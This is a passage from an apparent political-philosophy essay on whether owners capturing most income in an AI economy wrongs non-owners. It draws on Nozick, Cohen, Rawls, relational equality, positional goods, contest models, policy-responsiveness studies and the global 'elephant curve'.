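Everyone gains input, so the case meets Estlund's condition compared with the past. But the gap is now far larger than the roughly thirteenfold one between the top and bottom of his voucher scheme. He gives no figure for how much inequality is too much, but he warns that people who can slant the system in their own favour will often do so, sometimes without understanding what others legitimately need.

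In the voucher scheme, the big spenders' surcharges pay for everyone else's extra input, which may not be true in the running case. If the non-owners could spend their 6 whether or not the owners spent 94, the right comparison would be with a society where owners spent no more per person than non-owners. Relative to that society, the owners' extra spending would add nothing to the non-owners' input, and on Estlund's own assumptions it would make decisions worse.

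Estlund keeps one person, one vote throughout, so the non-owners would hold 95% of the votes in this version of the case. Whether they have enough influence depends on how far votes, rather than money, still decide policy.

The threshold for influence may depend on shares. Suppose a 100-seat assembly needs a two-thirds majority to change the constitution. A party with 34 seats can block an amendment that would abolish its supporters' benefits. If the assembly grows to 200 seats and the party to 40, it has more seats but has lost its veto. A sufficientarian can object to this relative decline without valuing equality, because the party no longer has enough influence to protect its supporters. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen similarly allow that relative deprivation can leave a person's freedom insufficient in absolute terms. The chapter *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues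 that sufficientarians should also accept an upper limit on wealth.

If the non-owners did keep a veto over everything that threatened them, the sufficientarian objection would largely disappear, and the remaining dispute would be about respect. Rondel suggests that equality could still matter in a society of millionaires and billionaires if the billionaires dominated the millionaires. Many political egalitarians think that giving some citizens more influence treats the rest as inferiors. Estlund disagrees, arguing that unequal influence expresses disrespect only when disrespect is the reason for it. On his view, a non-owner with a secure veto would have to show that the owners have more influence because of disrespect before she could call the arrangement insulting.

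## Deciding what "better off" is compared with

Someone who doubts that 600 is enough can still point out that it is far more than 60. This rising-tide argument doesn't need Frankfurt's threshold, but it needs a baseline, which is the situation we compare with people's present position to decide whether they are better or worse off. The past is the obvious baseline, but there are others, and the non-owners are far better off compared with some and far worse off compared with others.

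### Why a Pareto improvement can leave a complaint

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Compared with the past, the running case is a Pareto improvement in income as long as no individual non-owner's income falls. Most people would agree that such a change is better than no change, but it is harder to show that nobody has a complaint about it.

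Suppose two sisters inherit a chest containing $1,000 that opens only with both their keys. If one sister keeps $999 and gives the other $1, both are better off than if the chest had stayed locked. Both would also be better off with $500 each. The second sister can agree that $1 is better than nothing and still object to the split. Similarly, any division of the 10,000 that gives non-owners more than 60 and owners more than 40 is a Pareto improvement on the past. Non-owners could receive 61 or 9,959, and both divisions would meet the definition equally well.

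### Nozick's version of Locke's proviso

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of property around a similar condition. John Locke had argued in the seventeenth century that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided that they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, noticed that this proviso seems to undermine itself. If Yusuf takes the last plot of land, he breaks the rule, because he leaves none for Zoe. But if Yusuf may not take that plot, then Xavier, who took the one before it, left Yusuf with nothing he was allowed to take, so Xavier broke the rule too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the first.

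Nozick's solution was to weaken the proviso. When someone takes a thing, other people may lose the chance to acquire it, or they may no longer be able to use it freely as they did before. He counted only the second kind of loss, and he allowed owners to make up for it with other benefits. He thought private property usually provides enough of these benefits, because it encourages experiments and puts resources in the hands of people who can use them productively.

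The proviso still forbids the owner of the only water hole in a desert from charging whatever he likes, even if his was one of many until the others dried up. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, since he has not deprived anyone of the chemicals.

An AI company would presumably compare itself to the researcher. The comparison is fair insofar as the company created something new, but it weakens as the company uses up more land or electricity that other people need. Nozick also thought patents should expire around the time someone else would have made the same invention. By that reasoning, if a rival would have built an equivalent AI system three years later, the first company could not justify a permanent patent by arguing that nobody would otherwise have had the system.

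Whether people count as better off depends on the baseline. Nozick asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" and said that the question needed more investigation than he could give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he must have meant something like how well off people would be if all natural resources had stayed in common. Nozick called the baseline low. An income of 600 would easily meet it, 60 surely would too, and perhaps even 30 would.

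The proviso also ignores losses from competition. If I start making what you sell and take your customers, I have not worsened your position in Nozick's sense. A translator whose income disappears because AI does her job for almost nothing would have no complaint under the proviso, even if she ended up poorer. In this respect Nozick offers people less than the rising-tide argument, which requires them to gain.

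### Cohen's two-person world

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that this proviso was far too easy to satisfy. In *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), he explained why this matters. On the libertarian view, once someone has rightly acquired natural resources, nobody may take that property away or limit it. He developed his objection at greater length in his 1995 book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, with an example of a world containing only two people.

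In Cohen's example, A and B both live off land that nobody owns. Cohen used letters for the amounts, but suppose each gets 10 units of food a year. A then takes all the land and offers B a wage of 12 to work under A's direction. Because A organises the work well, the land now yields 32, and A keeps 20. B has more food than before, so Nozick's proviso is satisfied.

B can complain that he used to decide how to spend his day and now takes orders. He has also lost any say over the land. The proviso disregards these losses as long as B's gains outweigh them. This is odd for a libertarian theory, because libertarians do not usually think that A may rearrange B's life without his consent if B profits.

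B can also object to comparing his 12 only with the 10 he had when nobody owned the land. A's only advantage over B may be that A acted first. If B had acted first and was just as good an organiser, he would now have 20 and A would have 12. If the two had instead owned the land jointly, so that neither could use it without the other's agreement, B could have held out for more than 12 and for a part in the decisions.

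The objection applies to larger societies too. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, quotes Cohen's student Michael Otsuka, who points out that the proviso would let one person acquire all the land and hire everyone else, as long as their wages left them no worse off.

Nozick's partial answer is that people who believe in collective ownership also have to explain where it comes from, and why the people living in an area should have rights over its minerals that outsiders lack. We can't simply assume joint ownership as a neutral starting point. Cohen's example is also about land, which neither A nor B made. If A had invented a tractor instead, B would have a much weaker claim to an equal say over it. Nozick suggested measuring how much natural resources matter by the percentage of all income that comes from raw materials and unimproved land. The higher that percentage is in an AI economy, the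 stronger Cohen's objection is.

### Rawls's two demands

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was one of Nozick's main targets, set a stricter test for economic inequality. His difference principle permits inequality only if it makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three possible distributions of income:

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Total | Lowest income |
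|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| Distribution 2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| Distribution 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

Someone who wants the highest total would choose Distribution 2, while someone who follows the difference principle would choose Distribution 1. The principle requires the worst off to do as well as they could under any workable arrangement, so being better off than before is not enough. The running case fails this test if a tax could raise the non-owners from 600 to 2,000 without stopping the growth, but 600 might pass if nobody would have built the AI under a tax that high.

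Nozick objected that such a table omits information that any sensible judge would want before choosing among the distributions. Suppose that in Distribution 2, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In Distribution 1, A is partly freed but still exploited like a slave for one week a month, and in Distribution 3 he is completely free.

This is a good point, and it counts equally against anyone who concludes from "60 to 600" that the non-owners have nothing to complain about. Rawls's full theory can accommodate it, because his first principle takes priority over the difference principle. The first principle guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and requires the political liberties to have their "fair value". Roughly, this means that citizens with similar ability and motivation should have similar chances of influencing policy and holding office, however rich or poor they are. A higher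 income cannot make up for losing those chances. The running case could therefore satisfy the difference principle and still be unjust if the owners' wealth gave them control of politics.

### The running case against four baselines

To compare the baselines, suppose that without AI, growth would have raised non-owners' income from 60 to 90 and owners' income from 40 to 60, for a total of 150.

The past and the no-AI world give baselines of 60 and 90. A third baseline divides the gains equally between the two groups. Total income rises by 9,900, so each group would get 4,950 on top of what it had:

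60 + (10,000 − 100) ÷ 2 = 5,010

An equal split per person would give non-owners even more. If they are 95% of the population, they would get 60 + 0.95 × 9,900 = 9,465.

The fourth baseline is the deal that the non-owners would have struck while the economy still needed their labour. Nozick used a similar idea for cases in which one person infringes another's rights for gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the just division of the benefits is the one the two people would have agreed on beforehand. He did not extend this to ordinary competition, but a critic of the running case might do so.

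Suppose the non-owners could have prevented the AI economy by refusing to work on it. Without a deal, the two groups would have had 90 and 60. A deal adds 10,000 − 150 = 9,850, so:

agreed income = 90 + (non-owners' share of the surplus × 9,850)

If they bargained as equals and took half, they would get 5,015, almost the same as under the equal split. But millions of workers would find it hard to hold out together, so suppose they took a quarter.

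| Baseline | Non-owners' income on that baseline | How 600 compares |
|---|---|---|
| The past | 60 | 10 times as much |
| No AI | 90 | 6.7 times as much |
| Equal split of the gains | 5,010 | 12% as much |
| Earlier bargain for a quarter of the surplus | about 2,550 | 24% as much |

The quarter is a guess, but the formula gives the share at which the verdict would change. Non-owners would have accepted 600 only if they had settled for about 5% of the surplus. People accept such deals when they are desperate or badly organised, so what they would have agreed to may not be fair.

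Owners might reply that AI would have been built anyway, by other companies or in other countries. This would weaken the non-owners' bargaining position, but it would have to weaken it a great deal for them to agree to an income of 600. If the groups still split the surplus equally, that would happen only if the owners could have brought total income to about 8,980 without any deal, while the non-owners got 90.

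The right baseline depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that AI harmed the non-owners, we should compare their income with what they would have had without AI, which here is 90. Comparing it with their past income can mislead, because if they would have reached 700 without AI, then AI left them worse off even though their income rose tenfold. If the complaint is that the owners took more than their fair share, we need one of the last two baselines, or something like them, and an argument that the non-owners had a claim to that amount. Cohen and Nozick disagree about whether they had such a claim, and income figures can't resolve that disagreement.

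### Being wronged without being worse off

All four baselines are amounts of income, so they miss B's complaint about having to take orders. Such complaints are central to a school of thought called relational equality. In its best-known statement, published in 1999, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is about how people relate to one another and only indirectly about who has what. On her view, once everyone has what they need to function as an equal citizen, further gaps in income are not very troubling in themselves. How large a gap we can accept depends on how easily the rich can turn money into status and political influence.

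Niko Kolodny has developed the idea furthest. In *The Pecking Order*, he argues that neither Nozick's idea of freedom nor Rawls's idea of fair distribution can explain some of our most familiar political beliefs (Kolodny, 2023). Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, sets out the reasoning. We have claims that others improve our situation, for instance by providing goods or safety, and claims that they do not invade our bodies or property. Kolodny thinks that even if an ideal state met all these claims, we would still want it to justify its power over us, because some people in it would stand above the rest. He concludes that we also have a claim not to be anyone's inferior.

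A non-owner could have this complaint whichever income baseline we choose. Suppose twelve owners decide each year how much everyone else will receive, and they always choose 600. The non-owner is rich by past standards, and nobody has taken her property. But she depends on owners whom she cannot remove or overrule.

Defenders of the harmlessness claim can reply that the problem here is the owners' unchecked power, not their 94% share of income. Philip Pettit's theory of domination supports them. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in someone's choices more or less at will. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for her political views but lets her speak freely at election time. Whatever the size of his fortune, the employer dominates her even though he never interferes, because she speaks only with his permission.

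Pettit thinks people have enough protection from the rich if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and that social norms can sometimes provide this where the law does not. A non-owner with secure legal rights and a vote that counts might pass this test when non-owners receive only 6% of total income, while her grandmother might have failed it every day at work when they received 60%.

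This reply seems right about domination. It works less well against Kolodny, who also sees having less power than others as a problem in itself, for instance when the power is over how third parties behave. But Kolodny accepts many inequalities of power. Wilson lists several "tempering factors" that can remove the complaint, such as the ability to leave the relationship or an equal opportunity to influence those in charge. A small share of wealth would then be acceptable if the non-owners kept an equal opportunity to influence the government.

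Kolodny's complaint may not apply if AI systems, rather than their owners, end up with most of the power. Pettit notes that for Kolodny, only individual human beings can stand above or below one another in the relevant way. A person ruled by AI systems would then not be anyone's inferior, unless some human controlled those systems. Pettit's own account is easier to extend to AI systems, since he allows that a collective agent can dominate people, but we would have to show that the AI system is an agent and that nobody can check its power.

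## Testing whether influence can grow for everyone at once

Everyone's income can rise tenfold in the same decade, but everyone's political influence probably cannot, because many decisions have two opposing outcomes, and whoever gains influence over them takes it from the other side. Premise 2, that only absolute position matters, fails wherever the result depends on a person's share of some resource rather than the amount she has.

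### Goods that depend on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to explain why growth often disappoints people. Once most people have food, clothes and housing, they start to want things like a quiet house by the sea or a top job, and growth does little to increase the supply of these. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's concept as scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, can't be increased much or at all without a loss of quality. The limit may be physical, as with Old Master paintings, or social, as with an "undiscovered" holiday spot that loses its appeal once enough people discover it. Who gets these goods depends on rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. Hirsch thought the competition was wasteful, because spending more years in education to compete for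 leadership jobs does not create more of them.

Philosophers mostly use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 definition, under which a good is positional if its absolute value to its holder depends on her place in its distribution. Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. A competent lawyer helps a lot against an opponent who has none, but much less against an opponent who has twenty. Tyssedal considers Hirsch's concept more basic because it explains why rank matters in such cases. For example, campaign money is positional because only one candidate can hold the office.

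The economist Ugo Pagano's *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development* uses a stricter definition, in which a good is positional only if one person's positive amount requires someone else to have a negative amount. In his example, Robinson Crusoe can eat and build while alone on his island, but he cannot have power over anyone. When Friday arrives, Robinson can give commands, and Friday has to obey each one. Beaches don't meet this definition because two people can share one equally.

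Pagano concludes that people will invest too much in power. Suppose control over some decision is worth 5 to an owner, and a non-owner who loses it is worse off by 4. Their combined gain is 1 before counting what the owner spends to acquire control. If he can acquire it by spending 3, he will, because he still gains 2, but together they lose 2. An ordinary market doesn't prevent this, because the owner doesn't have to buy the non-owner's agreement.

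Pagano's argument applies to power over people, not to power to do things. It also allows for a society in which nobody has any power over anyone else. A group that loses all its power over others may have lost something it should never have had.

### What can grow and what cannot

Control over one's own life can grow for everyone. A non-owner with ten times her old income can leave a bad job, study or move to another city, and her neighbour can do the same. Rights to divorce or to refuse medical treatment can also expand for everyone.

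When people want incompatible things, influence cannot grow for all of them at once. Only one candidate can win a parliamentary seat, and if one lobbyist gets a clause into a bill, the lobbyist who wanted it out has failed. Advanced AI may give every litigant an excellent lawyer, and better arguments on both sides could make verdicts more accurate, which would benefit the public, but one side would still lose each case. Public attention is also limited, because an hour spent on one message is not available for another.

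Land in desirable places is the clearest economic case. Suppose a coast has 100 unowned plots, and each group bids a tenth of its income for them. Before AI, the non-owners bid 6 and the owners bid 4, so plots sell for 0.1 each and the non-owners get 60 of them. After AI, the non-owners bid 60 and the owners bid 940, so plots sell for 10 each and the non-owners get 6. The non-owners spend ten times as much as before but get a tenth as many plots, because the price has risen a hundredfold. To get 60 plots again while the owners bid 940, they would have to spend 1,410, more than twice their income of 600.

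The running case assumed constant prices, which may be realistic for food and electronics but cannot hold for land like this. The result also depends on who owns the coast at the start. If the non-owners already held 60 plots, they could keep them, or sell them at the new price for a full year's income. The auction therefore hurts renters and people born later who inherit nothing far more than it hurts existing landowners.

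### The contest function

Economists describe struggles over a prize with a contest function, which turns each side's resources into its share of the prize or its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock used a standard version in 1980 to study spending on political favours:

share = (own resources)^m ÷ sum of (each side's resources)^m

The exponent m measures how strongly the result responds to a lead in resources. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of money buys a ticket. When m is larger, a modest lead brings a large advantage, and when it is very large, the richer side almost always wins. When m is below 1, the poorer side's chance of winning is greater than its share of the resources.

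Suppose both groups put the same fraction of their income into politics. The fraction then cancels out, so the non-owners' share depends only on the two groups' incomes. Non-owners earn 60 and owners 40 before AI, and 600 and 9,400 afterwards. The table also shows how much of a public budget non-owners would direct if their share applied to spending. The budget is a fifth of total income, so it grows from 20 to 2,000.

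| m | Share before | Share after | Budget directed before | Budget directed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 20% | 11 | 403 |
| 1 | 60% | 6% | 12 | 120 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.4% | 14 | 8 |

The non-owners' share falls in every row. If both incomes had grown tenfold, no share would have changed, so growth alone preserves the non-owners' share only if it keeps pace with the owners'. The non-owners could also keep their old share by spending a larger fraction of their income on politics. If the owners spend 1% of their income, or 94, the non-owners would need to spend 23.5% of theirs, or 141, whatever the value of m.

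The budget columns partly support the rising-tide argument. If the groups can divide the prize, a small share of a huge budget may be worth more than a large share of a small one. Non-owners who direct 120 can build ten times as many parks as when they directed 12. But this depends on m, and with m = 2 the amount they direct falls along with their share. A larger budget also doesn't help when the prize is indivisible, as when a society decides whether to go to war or abolish a public pension. For such decisions, a group's share is its probability of getting its way, and with m = 1 the non-owners' probability falls from 60% to 6% however rich everyone becomes.

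The model treats each group as a team, which exaggerates the danger when owners disagree among themselves. If they split evenly over some policy, with 4,700 on each side, the non-owners' 600 would raise one side's chance from 50% to 53% when m is 1, and by more when m is larger. Both sides would have a reason to seek the non-owners' support. On questions where the owners agree, such as taxes on AI profits, the non-owners would not have this bargaining power.

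### How much people mind being behind

Some people would give up income to avoid being poorer than others. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. About half would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Far fewer made this kind of choice about holiday time. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2005 follow-up by the same researchers, in which health and safety were among the items where rank mattered least.

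Later surveys used larger and more representative samples. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) surveyed 1,552 people in Germany. They could choose €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, choose €4,000 while others received €6,000, or say they had no preference. Only 32.8% chose the lower income with the higher rank, and more chose the higher income. For leisure time, 25.3% preferred having less of it but more than others. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank on the income question, which suggests that the survey does measure concern for rank.

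The division between positional and other goods is not sharp. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption?* that relative position mattered even for holidays and insurance, while absolute amounts mattered even for cars and houses.

None of these surveys offered anything like the running case, in which a non-owner would have to give up nine-tenths of her new income to restore the old ranking. Extrapolating from them is risky, and the two usual models of concern for rank show why. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, explains that researchers assume people care either about the difference between their own income and the average or about the ratio between them. With w as the weight on other people's income, the models can be written as:

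difference version: satisfaction = own income − w × average income

ratio version: satisfaction = own income ÷ (average income)^w

Suppose the society has 100 people, 95 of them non-owners. A typical non-owner's income rises from 0.63 to 6.3, while the average income rises from 1 to 100. Mageli set the numbers in her survey so that choosing rank implied a w of at least about a third under the difference version. With w at a third, the difference version has the non-owner's satisfaction falling from 0.3 to about −27, which would make AI a catastrophe for that person. Under the ratio version, the non-owner's satisfaction about doubles. We cannot tell from surveys with modest gaps which version holds across a gap this large.

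Mageli also tested whether richer people care more about rank. She gave 1,300 Americans hypothetical choices at three levels, each double the one before. The level mostly did not affect their answers, except on income and test scores. So we have little reason to assume that concern about rank will either disappear or become dominant as people grow richer.

Dismissing these preferences as envy has some force against a complaint about a neighbour's bigger house, but it does not address political influence, which the surveys did not ask about. A person free of envy still has a reason to care if she can no longer stop a law that would ruin her.

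### Whether policy follows the rich

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known test of whether money buys influence in the United States. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. They also recorded which interest groups were for and against it.

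When Gilens and Page considered all three influences together, support from affluent people and interest groups strongly predicted whether a policy was adopted, but support from middle-income people barely did. Proposals that one in five affluent people favoured passed about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for proposals that four in five favoured. Middle-income people still often got what they wanted, but apparently because affluent people wanted it too.

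That agreement makes the result hard to interpret. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that Gilens and Page's statistical method could badly underestimate the middle's influence. But in the critics' figures, proposals that only the poor supported passed about 19% of the time, half the rate for proposals that only the rich or only the middle supported.

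Research on other countries also points to an advantage for the rich, though its size varies. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compared opinion with policy across many countries and found a small advantage. *Not Just Money* (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, found that policy in Germany followed the opinions of better-off citizens much more closely than those of the poor, even though private money plays a smaller part in campaigns there.

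A gap of 53 to 47 is much smaller than one would expect from a contest with m = 1, so equal votes and other protections probably limit the influence of money considerably. The figures are less informative about the running case, where the average owner ends up with about 300 times the income of the average non-owner. A household at the 90th percentile earns only about three times as much as a median one. People with median incomes could also still strike or leave their jobs during the period of the American study.

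### The sufficientarian reply

Sufficientarians can accept all this without becoming egalitarians. Axelsen and Nielsen's *Freedom from Duress* argues that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of life, including health, housing, education, political freedom and respectful relations with others. A surplus in one area does not make up for a shortage in another, so someone with a mansion but no political voice does not have enough.

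Axelsen and Nielsen think that how much is enough differs between areas. For housing, a decent absolute level will do, whatever others have. For political influence and social standing, a person can have enough only if others do not have significantly more. They give the example of a society that grants aristocrats a second vote. Everyone else, the plebs, still has one vote, but it now counts for less, and the law marks them as inferior citizens. Axelsen and Nielsen conclude that the plebs are worse off in absolute terms and no longer have enough.

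Suppose the aristocracy is 5% of the population. The plebs' share of the vote falls only from 95% to about 90%, so they could still outvote the aristocracy on anything. Most of the harm must therefore come from the insult of being ranked lower by law. In the running case, most of the harm may come from the loss of influence, because the non-owners could lose most of theirs through spending and lobbying without any such law. They would need to show that this loss itself puts them under pressure, for instance because they can no longer protect their benefits.

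The reply answers the objection that sufficientarianism ignores political inequality. Axelsen and Nielsen keep the negative thesis, that inequality does not matter among people who all have enough. But the harmlessness claim loses its support. An income of 600 no longer establishes that the non-owners have enough, because Premise 1 now includes a test of influence, which they may fail. If they pass, Axelsen and Nielsen would see nothing unjust in the owners' 9,400. Their example is a person who has a decent apartment and a secure standing in society but cannot afford a yacht.

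Monique Deveaux thinks the revised theory still concedes too little. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* (Deveaux, 2017) argues that keeping the negative thesis makes it harder to recognise how inequality harms people who are not poor. She discusses a study, begun in 1967, of more than 18,000 British civil servants. Men in the lower grades had three times the rate of heart disease of those at the top, though all earned well above the poverty line. Smoking, obesity and similar factors accounted for only about a third of the variation.

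This is awkward for Axelsen and Nielsen, who count health among the goods for which relative position matters little in itself. They could reply that men at such risk are under duress at work and so lack enough of something else. The study concerns low-ranking employees, and its researchers blamed stress and a lack of control over work, which might not affect a non-owner who no longer has a boss. But if every harmful inequality involves some shortage, the negative thesis will seldom apply to real societies. Axelsen and Nielsen admit that the effects of wealth on status and politics may be hard to remove. Where those effects can't be removed, their view will support much the same policies as an egalitarian's.

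### Cutting the link between wealth and influence

Defenders of unequal wealth can propose stopping money from buying influence. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) argues for taking this option seriously. Education helps people get ahead of one another only because employers reward it, Cass points out, and employers could ignore qualifications that a job does not require. Similarly, being poorer than others matters less if extra wealth buys consumer goods but not political influence or far better schooling and healthcare. Cass mentions Adam Smith's account of how rich landowners once gave up their power over other people for luxuries.

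Simply reducing the owners' resources might achieve less. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs that go to the most educated. If the gaps in education narrow but the ranking doesn't change, the same three people get the jobs. Politics would work like this if the bigger spender always won, as in the contest function with a very large m. With m = 1, halving the owners' political spending from 94 to 47 would raise the non-owners' share from 6% to about 11%. A spending limit therefore has to be strict to make much difference.

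A strict cap on each person's political spending could keep the non-owners' share from falling. Suppose again that 95% of people are non-owners and that they spend 6 on politics in total. If no owner may spend more than ten times what the average non-owner spends, the owners' total falls from 94 to about 3.2, and the non-owners' share rises to 66%, higher than it was before AI. The owners still have nearly all of their 9,400 to spend on other things.

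Equal votes help as well, but only to the extent that votes decide policy. Suppose votes determine a fraction v of what the government does and money determines the rest, with m = 1 and no cap:

non-owners' influence = v × 95% + (1 − v) × 6%

After AI, the result is above 50% only if v is more than about 49%, which means that elections must settle roughly half or more of what matters. Before AI, the non-owners had a majority of both votes and money, so the result would have been above 50% whatever v was.

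Cass thinks this approach fails for civic status, a person's rank as a citizen. Civic status consists in where someone stands relative to others, just as winning a race consists in finishing ahead of everyone else. Growth therefore cannot produce more of it, and it cannot be separated from relative position. Everyone can have an acceptable civic status only if all have equal status, and the institutions that confer it must openly give people their rights on the grounds that they are equals. A vote that the owners granted the non-owners as a favour, and could withdraw, would not meet this condition.

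A cap on campaign donations also wouldn't stop owners from paying for research institutes, buying newspapers or threatening to move their data centres abroad. The German findings suggest that better-off people keep an advantage even where private campaign money matters less, perhaps because politicians tend to come from the same circles. Non-owners would also have to win a political contest to get a cap adopted. With m = 1 and no help from votes, their chance of winning it is 60% at the start of the transition and 6% at the end.

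## Checking the claim against the winners and losers of globalization

Between 1988 and 2008 the world went through a mild version of the running case. Average income rose by about a quarter and most groups gained, but the lower half of the population in several rich countries gained much less than others. Many commentators have blamed this for later votes for Donald Trump and Europe's radical parties. If they are right, relative decline can do damage even while incomes rise, and that would count against Premise 2, that only absolute position matters.

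### Building the elephant curve

Most of this debate goes back to one chart by Christoph Lakner of the World Bank and Branko Milanovic of the City University of New York. No household survey covers the whole world, so Lakner and Milanovic (2015), in *Global Income Distribution*, combined 565 national surveys taken around five benchmark years to rank everyone by income. They divided each country's population into tenths and assigned everyone in a tenth that group's average income. They then adjusted for inflation and for differences in the cost of living between countries.

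This let them line up the world's people from poorest to richest and divide them into percentiles, so that 80% of people fall below the 80th percentile. They did this for 1988 and 2008, and calculated how much average income had grown at each percentile. Commentators thought the graph looked like an elephant, with a high back around the middle, a dip near the 80th to 85th percentiles, and a raised trunk at the top.

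The table gives their figures for three parts of the curve, in 2005 dollars. Each group's share comes from comparing its average income with the world average.

| Part of the world distribution | Income in 1988 | Income in 2008 | Growth | Share of world income in 1988 | Share in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th to 60th percentile | $791 | $1,359 | 72% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $7,414 | $7,754 | 5% | 22.5% | 18.9% |
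| Top 1% | $38,964 | $64,213 | 65% | 11.8% | 15.7% |
| Whole world | $3,295 | $4,097 | 24% | 100% | 100% |

People between the 80th and 90th percentiles gained slightly in absolute terms but clearly declined in relative terms. The top 1% gained nearly four percentage points of world income, more than the 2.6 points gained by the 40th to 70th percentiles combined. Percentage growth rates don't show this difference, because 65% of a large income is far more money than 72% of a small one.

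### Who was in the dip

The chart compares positions in the income ranking, and different people may hold the same position in different years. It therefore does not by itself show that the lower middle class of the rich world gained nothing in twenty years, as a popular reading held. Kharas and Seidel (2018), in *What's Happening to the World Income Distribution?*, give the example of the poorest 5%, who were largely Chinese, Indians and other Asians in 1988 but mostly Indians, Nigerians and other Africans in 2008. The growth rate at that end of the chart compares the incomes of two different groups.

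The countries in the data also changed. *Examining an elephant* (Corlett, 2016), a report for the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, found that only 60 countries had surveys for both years. Several poor countries, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, entered the data only later and pulled the averages down. When Corlett used only those 60 countries, average growth was 32% rather than 24%, and incomes around the 80th percentile grew slowly instead of stagnating.

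Population growth had a larger effect. In 1988, the poorest tenth of Americans were between the 70th and 75th percentiles. Because poor countries' populations grew faster, those Americans would have moved up to between the 75th and 80th percentiles by 2008 even if nobody's income had changed. The richest urban Chinese would have taken their old place with incomes of about $1,500, compared with the Americans' $2,600, so the chart would have shown a fall in income there. Corlett calculated that this effect alone would have lowered incomes around the 75th percentile by about a quarter.

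The collapse of incomes in the former Soviet satellites and the Baltic states in the early 1990s deepened the dip further, but it had little to do with Chinese factories. Japan deepened it too. Its economy was weak, but its survey figures also look wrong. They show average income falling by 24% between 2002 and 2008, while output per person rose by 8%. Corlett suspects that the figures combine two surveys that were not comparable.

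Without these countries, average income in the remaining rich economies grew by 52% over the twenty years. This figure is slightly too high for the rich world as a whole, because Corlett counted Germany among the former Soviet satellites and left it out. In *Global income distribution*, a World Bank summary of their research, Lakner and Milanovic report that people around the middle of the German distribution gained only 7%.

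The dip also appears in a second curve, in which Lakner and Milanovic followed each tenth of a country's population from its 1988 position in the global distribution. Growth was still slowest around the 85th percentile. About 365 million of the 420 million people between the 81st and 90th percentiles lived in rich economies, a category that includes some formerly communist countries. Most of these 365 million were in the lower halves of their national income distributions.

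Kharas and Seidel think Westerners were less prominent at the very bottom of the dip, estimating that only 36% of the people there lived in the United States, Canada or Western Europe. But in their own breakdown by country, the figure is about two-thirds for the 81st to 85th percentiles, so a small change in where the bottom is placed makes a large difference to the Western share.

The United States fits the popular reading best. In Corlett's figures, average American income grew by 41%. The top tenth gained 68%, while each of the bottom six tenths gained between 20% and 30%. Each one's share of national income therefore fell by roughly 8% to 15%, although all of them were better off. Trade makes up a smaller part of the American economy than of most other rich economies, which is one reason Corlett thinks domestic policy matters as much as global competition.

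### Top incomes and later years

Household surveys miss many of the very rich. Facundo Alvaredo, Thomas Piketty and colleagues at the *World Inequality Report* tried to correct for this by adding tax records and national accounts. In their version of the curve, featured by the American Economic Association, the richest 1% received more than twice as much of the growth in world income from 1980 to 2016 as the poorest half of humanity. The Center for Global Development's *Chart of the Week #1* (2018) notes that this version also shows slower gains for much of the world.

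Kharas and Seidel found nearly the opposite. They used newer price comparisons, moved the period to 1993–2013 and covered 159 countries. When they followed the same national deciles over time, those that started poorer generally grew faster, and the upturn at the top of the elephant chart disappeared. The deciles that started at the top gained only about 13%.

The *World Inequality Report* counts income before taxes and benefits, while Kharas and Seidel use household spending where they can. Spending is the better guide to whether people have enough, since it reflects taxes and benefits. Income before tax is probably more useful for judging influence, because money that a rich family does not spend on itself can still buy a newspaper or fund a campaign. Neither version is fully reliable for the richest people. Surveys undercount them, and the *World Inequality Report* had to apply a combined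 Chinese and Indian distribution to other Asian countries, including Japan.

In a later update for Social Europe, Milanovic reported that surveys showed incomes in China growing by about 10% a year between 2008 and 2018. As Asians moved up the world ranking, they overtook many people in the lower parts of rich countries' income distributions.

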